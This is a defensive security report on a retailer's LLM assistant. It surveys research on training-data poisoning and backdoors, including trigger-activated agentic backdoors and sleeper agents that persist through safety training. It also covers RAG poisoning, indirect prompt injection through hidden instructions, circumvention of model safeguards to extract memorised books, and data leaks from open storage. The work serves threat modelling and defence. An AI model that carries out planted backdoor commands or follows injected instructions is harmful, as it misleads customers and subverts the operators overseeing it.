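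Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request carried the user name Michael, and each answer was a name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. When "Michael" then asked general questions, the model answered in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. This rose to 71.9% after the team added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, with modern bird names as answers. The model still answered other users normally.

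Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. If every example has both the name Michael and an old-fashioned answer, the data don't show whether the style goes with the name or with the question about birds, and training tends to link it to the question. Adding clean examples without the name makes the model link the style to the name instead. In their experiments, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

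The retailer might buy a batch of labelled tickets, fine-tune a trial model on that batch alone, and find nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the same batch could still produce a backdoor when mixed with the retailer's own clean tickets. A trial on the full mixture would be a better test, though the testers would still need to find the trigger.

### Private buckets and the public web

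Someone without access to a company's storage can still poison a model by changing public material that the company will later collect. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

An attacker can buy a dataset's expired domains and change the content at the listed addresses, so that people who download the dataset get different content from what its compiler saw. This is an example of split-view poisoning. The attack works because the lists of addresses rarely change after publication. In 2023, buying enough domains would have cost an estimated $60 to $1,000, or thereabouts. A downloader could detect the substitution if the compiler had recorded a hash of each file.

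Frontrunning poisoning targets datasets built from scheduled copies of a public site. An attacker edits a Wikipedia page shortly before it is copied, so the copy keeps the malicious text even though editors may quickly remove it from the site. The 2023 study found that Wikipedia's copying process went through articles in a predictable order, which let an attacker work out when it would reach a given page. Souly and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker could have changed up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining dataset. Checking a hash doesn't protect against this attack, because the official copy already contains the malicious text.

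Both estimates describe the datasets of that time. More recently, Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which are spread across far more sites. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for pretraining, and simulated the attack on the stored copies to avoid harming live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools, but they tested only one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that cannot be seen from stored pages.

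With write permission on the retailer's corpus, the same attacker would need to add only 250 files, and could do so after the cleaning job had run. Discussing the 250-document result, Anthropic says that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into the dataset at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Write access to a bucket removes that difficulty. It also makes attacks that require poisoning a given percentage of the data practical, since an intruder can replace 40% of a private corpus much more easily than 40% of the web.

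Unlike someone posting a comment, an intruder writing to a private bucket needs a stolen key or some other way past the access rules, and can leave a record in the logs. Poisoning a private corpus also affects fewer people, because only its owner's models train on it.

### Does later training remove the poison?

After pretraining, developers normally train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of this process. In a small test, they fine-tuned the version of GPT-3.5 that switched to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples counteracted the exact behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who did not know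 about the backdoor might not think to include them.

Planted preferences also faded after clean fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiments, and more so in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

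An attack counted as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task. When the trigger was a company name that could occur naturally in a file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters worked much less well, succeeding on 10.5% of tasks for the largest model. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

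Graf's team and Hu's team measured different things. Clean training may have less opportunity to correct a backdoor than a preference between two companies, because a backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, while the preference can influence any answer on the subject. Neither study tested that explanation directly. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models. Those backdoors also persisted through safety training, and were more persistent in larger models.

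The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' result came to about 500,000 short documents, so the result does not show that 250 could have planted their backdoor. When they trained one 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of tasks. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison is rough, since the models and triggers differed, but it suggests that a complicated behaviour needs much more poison than a simple one.

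The retailer's developers would start from a model that another company had already trained for safety. Their own fine-tuning would probably be the last stage, with no later training to weaken the effect of any poisoned support tickets. The original model could also contain a backdoor, which fine-tuning on clean tickets might not remove. NSA advises organisations in this position to ask the model's developer for assurances about the training data, including a formal certification that it contains no known compromised material.

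### Is poisoning a practical threat?

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early threat model published in 2023 by the AI Village, a community interested in AI security, leaves out training data poisoning. Its author, the cybersecurity consultant GTKlondike, was modelling an application whose LLM was already complete, so attacks on training were out of scope. GTKlondike also wanted to see an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or a real case from outside academic research, before adding poisoning to the list. GTKlondike accepted that poisoning could happen if an attacker gained a developer's access to the training data, or if developers accepted data directly from untrusted sources, as with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from the public.

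Others in the field disagreed even then. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, put training data poisoning third on its first list for LLM applications (OWASP, 2023). The 2026 revision puts a broader entry, "data and model poisoning", fifth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

GTKlondike's request for real cases was reasonable. In a talk that shares its title with the paper *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) observed that about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had been published but that there were "almost no 'real' attacks".

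Since then, researchers have learned much more about what poisoning can do, though the experiments have limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues trained models to output gibberish, not to steal data, and that those models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a planted dangerous action can survive further training on clean data, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

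These doubts about scale mainly concern pretraining the largest models. They matter less for the retailer, because Souly and colleagues ran some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through a service that any customer could use.

The leaked write tokens that Truffle Security found and the intrusions by Storm-0501 and at Hugging Face are also better evidence that attackers can get the access GTKlondike described. None of the reports on these cases describes a poisoned model. But a backdoored model can pass its usual tests, so a victim might not know, and the lack of reports is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

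GTKlondike's other reason still makes sense for a company that only runs a finished model, although that company has to consider someone altering the documents its model reads when answering questions. The retailer, however, fine-tunes on tickets from its own storage bucket, so its threat model needs to include anyone who can write to that bucket.

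## What can someone do by changing the content that a running application reads?

A poisoned training corpus has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. Altered reference documents can do harm much sooner, because the application looks them up for every question. If an intruder changed "30 days" to "90 days" in the retailer's returns policy, the model would accurately summarize the false policy for customers after the next index update, even though its parameters had not changed.

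Other application content takes effect at different times.

| Target | What the intruder needs | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference documents | Write permission on the bucket | Wrong answers on the subject of the document | From the next index update until someone restores the file and updates the index again |
| Vector index | Write permission on the index | Wrong answers, although the files are correct | From the change until someone corrects or rebuilds the index |
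| Prompt templates | Write permission on the templates | Changed behaviour in every conversation | From when the application loads the template until it loads a correct one |
| Stored feedback | A customer account, or write permission on the logs | Poisoned training data | From the next training run until the retailer replaces the model |
| Files that trigger jobs | Permission to upload a file | The job acts on the intruder's file with its own permissions | One run, but whatever the job changed stays changed |

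### From a bucket to an answer on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases is a managed RAG service that indexes and searches the documents in a customer's bucket. The customer has to run a sync after changing any files, as AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains, and with most vector databases new text can then take a few more minutes to become searchable. A newer version of the service also needs a sync after each change, according to AWS's *Sync a data source*.

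An intruder who can write to the bucket therefore doesn't need access to Bedrock, the model or the application. The service reads the altered file and updates the index using its own role's valid permissions, much as a training job reads a poisoned corpus.

The wait for the next sync gives the retailer some time to notice a bad edit, but many companies would rather not wait because staff want their changes to appear quickly. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, suggests running the sync on a schedule or whenever someone uploads a file. AWS News' *Build and deploy an automatic sync solution for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes a fuller design that responds to every change in the bucket. With this design, a false policy could reach customers within minutes, though a correction would arrive just as fast.

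Removing a source doesn't always remove its content from the index. A deleted file's content stays there until the next sync. AWS's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* shows that a customer who disconnects a whole data source can also choose to keep the index entries made from it. If the retailer disconnected a compromised bucket with that option selected, the false passages could remain in the vector database.

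*Bedrock or Bedsand* (Torkura, 2024) calls the use of S3 for these documents Bedrock's "Achilles heel". Torkura co-founded a company that sells simulated cloud attacks, but the basic point follows from AWS's own documentation. The article classifies the threat as "poisoning training data", which could lead an incident response team to retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it.

### How many documents does it take?

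Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that the size of a collection, even one with millions of documents, offers little protection against a false document. They reasoned that the search must retrieve the inserted text for the chosen question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. A text written for one question can meet both conditions, however many unrelated documents surround it.

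In one experiment, researchers inserted five texts per question into a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the model gave the answer the attacker wanted to 97% of the questions. The attacker knew the questions in advance but could not read the database, query the model or use the search component.

The application in that experiment retrieved only five passages at a time, so the attacker's texts could fill all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested this one-text attack on four RAG application designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions and a database of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker knew each question and its correct answer, but not how the application worked.

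Korn compared inserted passages crafted to claim that the correct answer was out of date with passages that simply stated the wrong answer in an ordinary style. The table shows how often each type succeeded when the application retrieved it, counting only questions that the application normally answered correctly.

| Design | Crafted passage | Ordinary false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, with one search and one answer | 81.9% | 49.3% |
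| An agent that can search repeatedly | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| A debate between model instances, each given one document | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| A model that writes code to sift a large set of passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The search almost always found the crafted passage. In the first three designs, it found the ordinary one for only about 61.5% of questions, so an unskilled attacker would succeed less often than the last column suggests. The debate figures are less reliable because Korn's version of that design often failed to answer even without an attack. The code-writing design typically had about 2,600 passages to compare, whereas plain RAG had ten, so Korn could not tell whether the extra passages or the method of comparison made the code-writing design more robust.

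The retailer's assistant uses plain RAG, the most vulnerable design in the table, and it could be even more vulnerable than Korn's figures suggest, for two reasons. Korn added false passages and left the true ones in place, but someone with write permission on the retailer's bucket can overwrite the real policy, leaving nothing to contradict the false one. Korn's questions were also about public facts, which the model may have learned in training, whereas it would not have learned one shop's returns policy.

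The ordinary false passage is also a reasonable stand-in for an honest mistake, such as an old policy that nobody deleted. A retailer that checks its documents for tampering would find some such mistakes too.

### Counting successes

Reported attack success rates depend heavily on how a study defines success. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used a second model to judge whether each response actually endorsed the false answer. With one poisoned passage per question, 60 of 100 responses from a small Llama model mentioned the false answer, but the judge found that only 35 endorsed it. Another nine were unclear.

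Counting every response that mentions the false answer can also make a working defence look ineffective. When Dahal and Xiong added a filter called TrustRAG, 60 responses still mentioned the false answer, but only 11 endorsed it. Korn's results are less affected because Korn did not count responses that also gave the correct answer.

### Changing the search

The retailer could make false documents harder to retrieve, but the best search method depends on how the attacker wrote them. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack used a pair of documents tuned to the numerical representations in a vector index. A search that used only those representations retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, while a search that also used keywords retrieved both in none. Attacks designed for the combined search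 succeeded 20–44% of the time in a smaller test.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found keyword search the most exposed of the three methods it compared. The poisoned passages shared many words with the questions, and keyword search ranks passages by shared words. Together, the two studies favour a combined search over either method alone, though neither suggests that a combined search would stop an attacker who knew about it.

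Pereira and colleagues also found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a poisoned one by about nine percentage points. Adding a second database with clean copies of the documents pushed poisoned passages down the ranking, but most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker could poison both databases. A second database would therefore help the retailer only if the same stolen key could not change it.

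### False facts and hidden instructions

An attacker can insert instructions for the model as well as false facts for it to pass on to the user. The instructions might tell the model to ignore its template or disclose what a customer has said. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the developers' instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and may not distinguish between them.

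The false returns policy misleads people who ask about returns, but a hidden instruction could affect anything the application can do. For example, an assistant that can issue refunds might issue one to the wrong person. Staff who open the file may also be unable to see the instruction. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of the web that confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

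Rai trained a small model to read a user's question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that did not belong there. The surrounding text matters because a sentence such as "Delete all previous output" is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article. On test data made by the same process as its training data, the detector caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. It caught almost none of the false facts from Zou and colleagues' experiment, because those passages are fluent statements that contain no instructions.

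*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found the same split within a single experiment. Its detector caught every document with an added instruction and about half of those with an added contradiction. It caught none of the documents in which only a name or number had been swapped, which is the same kind of edit as changing 30 days to 90 in the retailer's policy. Each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%.

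Some filters for false facts compare the retrieved text with what the model already knows, and others have the model answer from separate groups of passages and take a vote. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five defences against attacks that each inserted one document of at most 100 words. A defence that used the model's own knowledge kept the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less, but on the smaller GPT-5-mini the rates were 31–77%. Voting worked well in most cases, though the most successful attack against it still succeeded 44% of the time. These figures count any mention of the false answer as a success, so they probably overstate the harm.

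Neither approach suits the retailer's policy very well. The model has no information of its own about the correct returns period, and a vote requires several genuine passages on the subject when there may be only one.

Telling the model to be sceptical of its sources is easier, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that sceptical instructions cut the success rate of a simple false statement on GPT-5.2 from 55% to 14% in one set of questions. On the much smaller Mistral-7B, the rate fell only from 68% to 61%. Dahal and Xiong's cautionary prompt increased their small Llama model's endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 61 in 100. The retailer would have to test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

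A newer model may resist direct instructions better but remain nearly as vulnerable to false updates. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, text written as a direct instruction succeeded 91–99% of the time on GPT-5.2 but only 53–57% on GPT-5.5. False updates succeeded 80–91% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 69–91% on GPT-5.5. Good results against injected instructions are therefore little reason to stop checking the documents.

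### The index and the templates

An intruder who can write directly to the vector database can insert a passage that exists in no file, or remove the entry for a real passage. Staff who check the bucket will find nothing wrong with the documents. A routine sync may not repair the damage, because Bedrock skips unchanged files and would probably leave any false index entries for them in place. Rebuilding the index from documents known to be good is safer.

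Bedrock also lets users add, change or delete documents in the knowledge base without waiting for a sync, according to AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base*. The retailer should treat permission to use this feature as permission to change the assistant's answers, even for someone who cannot write to the database itself.

The application includes the prompt template every time, regardless of what a search returns. If the retailer's template contains an instruction never to discuss another customer's order, an intruder could delete that sentence and weaken the rule in every conversation. The change would take effect when the application next loaded the template. An application that keeps a copy in memory could continue using the altered version after someone had restored the file, until it reloaded the template or restarted.

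Experiments on tampering with stored templates are hard to find. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) examines a related case, an application that looks up 60 stored policy rules. The attackers wrote false rules that ranked highly for every type of request, without knowing what users would ask. An intruder may not need to target a particular question in such a small collection. The application still had to retrieve the false rules, so the experiment does not measure the effect of changing a template that is always present.

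### Feedback that becomes training data

If the retailer fine-tunes on past conversations, customers can poison the training data without access to its storage. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, describes users giving high ratings to malicious answers so that later training reinforces them. The article says this has worked against several public models, but it names only Microsoft's Tay.

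The assistant writes half of each conversation, so the customer has to coax it into giving a bad answer, and the developers then have to select that conversation for training. Selection could be easier to achieve if the developers choose only highly rated conversations, because the customer controls the rating. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to change GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour, which one person with several accounts might be able to supply.

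An intruder who can write to the logs has a simpler task, because they can invent both the question and the answer. They could plant a falsehood or a backdoor this way.

Tampering with a reference document can also corrupt the training data this way. While the false returns policy is in the index, the assistant gives wrong answers and the application saves them. Restoring the correct policy doesn't fix the saved answers. If developers later fine-tune on that week's conversations, they will train the model on a 90-day limit that no longer appears in any document. The retailer should therefore exclude the affected conversations from training after an incident.

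### Files that start automated jobs

Bedrock's automatic sync starts whenever a file arrives, and the retailer might use a similar job to convert uploaded manuals to plain text. Such a job runs with its own permissions, so a file that exploits a flaw in it could give an intruder access that the uploader lacks, as happened at Hugging Face.

Microsoft describes a more direct route on Azure, where some of these programs keep their code in storage. An intruder who can write to that location might replace the code. The new version would then run under the program's identity each time a file, a web request or a timer triggered it, until someone restored the original. Microsoft reports no case of this.

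Jobs can also spread a bad file. Azure can automatically copy new files from one container to another, and Microsoft warns that an intruder who controls the source could use this to place files in a destination that other systems trust. If the retailer copied its reference documents to a second region this way, a false document added in the first region would soon be in both. To clean up, staff would have to trace the file through every job that had handled it, including any that fed the training corpus.

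## What is disclosed when someone can read a store?

Reading a store doesn't change its contents, so the assistant keeps working, its answers stay correct, and staff have no fault to investigate. Data can leak when someone downloads it directly, when an answer reveals documents meant for someone else, or when the model repeats training data it has memorised.

A single support ticket could leak from the retailer by any of these routes. The original is in a bucket, the search index has a copy if staff use old tickets as reference material, and the model may retain parts of it after fine-tuning. Deleting the original doesn't remove the indexed copy or anything the model retained.

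### Stores left open

302.ai gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one service, so it handles both their prompts and the models' answers. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported that anyone could open one of 302.ai's Azure buckets. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.7 terabytes. Cybernews could not determine why the bucket was open but thought it was probably an accident.

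Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the volume. The more than 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files but included some of the most personal material. Each log recorded the user's prompts, the answers, the model used and the time. Some also contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. About 26,000 ZIP archives also held conversation data, including files that users had attached.

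Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. Notion, which makes note-taking software, had a similar problem with its supplier Fireworks AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI exposed some of the chats people had with Notion's AI. If the retailer sent its customers' questions through an intermediary, its threat model would have to include the intermediary's storage as well as its own.

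Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that also passes questions to other companies' models, exposed far more conversations. An independent researcher known as Harry could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The messages included questions about suicide and making drugs.

Codeway, the Turkish company behind the app, kept this data in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for mobile apps. 404 Media reports that Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that this was enough to reach the stored data, while Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* attributes the exposure to security rules that someone had mistakenly set to public. In either case, the service did not check whether the person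 requesting a conversation had taken part in it.

Public rules of this kind can also allow tampering, because they can let strangers change or delete data, as Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) points out. Harry later scanned 200 iPhone apps and reportedly found the flaw in 103 of them, though that proportion would apply to apps in general only if the 200 were a fair sample.

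An older case, from 2024, shows the kinds of documents people give to a business's chatbot. WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots, left 346,381 files in an open Google Cloud bucket. They included passports, medical records, CVs and travel itineraries, according to *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024). WotNot said it had changed the bucket's access policy for a specific purpose and had not properly checked who could access it afterwards. It said the bucket served free-plan users and that enterprise customers had private systems.

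| Service | How long the data was open | Response | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai | Not reported | The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company | None found |
| Chat & Ask AI | Unknown; Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026 | Codeway reportedly fixed all its apps within hours | Harry took a sample; nothing is known about anyone else |
| WotNot | At least from 27 August 2024 until November | WotNot took more than two months to close the bucket after the first warning on 9 September | None reported |

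The November date comes from SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot's misconfigured cloud database*. The bucket was already open when Cybernews found it in August, so the full period of exposure was probably longer.

### Exposed data and stolen data

None of these reports shows that a criminal copied anything. Harry did copy some of the Chat & Ask AI data, a million messages from 60,000 users, to analyse it. Cybernews found no sign of malicious downloads at 302.ai, but outside researchers can't normally see a company's storage logs. The company can't check either if it never switched on object-level logs.

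Besides the indexes of public buckets, there are search engines that list unprotected devices and databases. Malwarebytes (2025) describes them in an article about another chatbot database, which attackers could have come across at any time over several months.

Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, has more direct evidence that outsiders read what people send to AI services. Between July and November 2026, it submitted about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials, which raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties visited the addresses and tried the AWS keys. Dragos found evidence that intruders had compromised some providers, and that some companies running models for a marketplace had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation.

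Somebody therefore read those prompts and acted on them, but may not have got them from a bucket, since a company that runs a model can also copy prompts as they arrive. The intrusions that Sysdig and Microsoft investigated are better evidence of theft from storage, because in both the intruder copied the victim's data out.

The retailer should plan for both situations. If it finds its chat-log bucket open and has no access logs for it, it can't honestly tell customers that nobody read their chats.

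### A bucket that users did not expect

An application can also collect data that its users never meant to store. In July 2026, a researcher publishing as cereblab found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), was copying entire code repositories, including each project's files and change history, to a Google Cloud bucket that xAI controlled.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher cereblab put a file with a unique marker in a repository, told the assistant not to open it, and then recovered the file from an intercepted upload. In another test, on a 12-gigabyte repository, the assistant sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gigabytes to storage. According to cereblab, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the upload happened regardless of which files the assistant read.

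The upload included the project's history, so it could contain a password that a developer had deleted years earlier. When the assistant opened a file of fake passwords that cereblab had planted, it also sent them to storage without masking them. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference, because it controlled only whether xAI could train on the data.

The intercepted traffic shows that xAI's storage accepted the files. It doesn't show that xAI trained on them or that its staff read them.

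The uploads had stopped by 13 July, after a change on xAI's servers. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then, but Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion or how many of them the uploads had affected. xAI later said, in a statement quoted in Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), that it had kept data by default during the early beta and had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. This is compatible with cereblab's result if xAI meant a different setting from "Improve the model", but users could easily have confused the two settings.

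The retailer's developers might use a similar tool on code that contains a storage key, and the key would end up in another company's bucket. The retailer's own assistant might also save more than anyone intended. For example, if a developer turned on detailed debug logging to investigate a fault and forgot to turn it off, every order the assistant looked up would go into a log. A data flow diagram based on the original design would show neither flow, which is a good reason to check what the buckets actually contain.

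### Answers that reveal other people's documents

A RAG application searches its index under its own role, which can usually read every document there. Unless the developers add a filter, the results do not depend on who is asking.

Suppose the retailer's staff put their guidance on detecting refund fraud in the same index as the public returns policy. A customer who asks why a refund is late might then receive an answer based on the fraud guidance. The developers could use the prompt template to tell the model not to reveal internal documents, but the model would still receive the text and might repeat it. It is safer to give the model only passages that the customer is allowed to see.

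Repeated questioning can recover much of a document collection. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues asked 100 questions of customised versions of ChatGPT that could search uploaded files. They extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book verbatim, but only 3% of a collection of about 1.6 million words. Newer models may resist such requests better, but the retailer's policies would be a small collection, and a patient user might still extract most of it.

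An answer can also give a user access to the storage itself. Blueinfy's *Unauthorized Data Access using Azure SAS URLs* describes a security review of a RAG application that linked to each source it cited so that users could check the answers. Each link contained a shared access signature token, which was meant to let the user download the cited document but covered the whole container. A user who opened the link in an ordinary storage-management program could browse all the files in the container, including files they had no right to see.

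The links, which were meant to make the answers more trustworthy, also gave every user write access, although users were never supposed to upload anything. Someone could have added a file with hidden instructions, which the application might then have retrieved while answering another person's question, corrupting the answer.

After the review, the developers stopped showing these links to users. A separate program now checks each user's permissions before sending a file. The developers also limited the tokens to reading specific documents and made them expire sooner. Blueinfy found the problem during testing and reports no misuse.

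Misuse of such a link, unlike a leak through the wording of an answer, could show up in object-level logs, because the requests reach the storage service from the user's own network address.

### Training data that the model repeats

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorised text four commercial models released in 2025 would reproduce. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation matched the real text, they kept asking for more. Their score counted only long passages nearly identical to the book.

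Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 before either model would start reproducing the text. GPT-4.1 later refused to continue, so its low score doesn't mean that it had memorised little. The settings also differed between models, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

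A famous novel is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used models with publicly available parameters, which let them calculate the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would produce exactly the next 50. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

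Repetition probably explains much of the difference. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models were more likely to reproduce a passage if it appeared more often in the training data. Larger models also memorised more, and models reproduced more memorised text when prompted with longer excerpts from the original.

One complaint among the retailer's 20,000 tickets is more like the obscure novel. However, fine-tuning often uses each example several times, and an email thread may repeat a customer's address in every reply. Removing duplicates and personal details before training should lower the risk. The retailer can't tell from the experiments on books how many of its tickets would leak, so its testers would have to try extracting some from the finished model.

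An outsider who wants a particular ticket may also need to know part of it already, to give the model something to continue. Read permission on the model files makes extraction easier, because an intruder can copy the model and try any number of prompts in private, without the live application's filters or usage limits. They can also calculate probabilities directly, as Cooper and colleagues did. The retailer should therefore restrict access to the model files as strictly as access to the tickets.

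### Text recovered from a vector index

A vector index represents each passage as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many vector databases also store the passage itself next to the numbers, because the application has to give the model readable text. Bedrock's knowledge bases work this way. An intruder who can read such an index can copy the passages without having to reconstruct them from the numbers.

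OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) summarises a Legit Security investigation that found hundreds of open-source LLM servers and vector databases leaking data online, including emails, financial records and keys. The total combines servers and databases, so it doesn't show how many vector databases were open. The owners have since secured most of the affected servers.

Leaving the text out of the index would help, but the vectors alone can reveal a lot. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind a vector. Their program converted each guess into a vector, compared it with the original vector, and used the difference to improve the guess. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered 89% of patients' full names from the vectors of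 hospital notes.

Exact recovery was much harder for longer texts. With passages of up to 128 tokens and a commercial OpenAI model, the program recovered only 8% exactly. Passages in the retailer's index would probably be a few hundred tokens long, so an intruder with only the vectors might not get the exact wording but might still breach a customer's privacy by learning their name and the subject of their complaint.

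Morris and colleagues' method needs access to the model that produced the vectors, because the program has to test its guesses. An attacker can easily get that access when the retailer uses a popular model that anyone can rent. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inferred some of what the original documents were about without it. They translated vectors from an unknown model into the format of a known one, and needed no matching pairs of texts to learn from.

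The retailer should therefore protect its vector index at least as strictly as the most sensitive document in it. When a customer asks the retailer to delete their data, staff also need to remove the matching index entries, including any in old copies of the index.

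## Which access and data-protection controls work against which threat?

Each control blocks only some routes to the data. Even if the retailer encrypted every bucket and blocked public access, its assistant might still learn from poisoned tickets or quote the fraud guidance to a customer.

NSA's guidance lists ten practices for securing AI data. Some, such as hashes and digital signatures, help detect changes, while others restrict access to the data or reduce how much could be stolen. The list is useful for checking whether a team has missed anything, but it covers access rules in only a few sentences. The cloud providers' documentation explains in more detail how those rules work and which protections customers get by default.

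### Blocking public access

A public access block is a setting that overrides any rule opening a bucket to everyone. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that S3 compares the bucket's settings with the account's and applies the strictest combination. If an employee of the retailer tried to add a rule letting anyone read the chat logs, S3 would reject it. If the bucket already had such a rule, strangers could no longer use it to read the logs.

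Blocking public access mainly prevents disclosure, but it also prevents tampering when a policy would otherwise let strangers upload files, as AWS's example of a public policy would.

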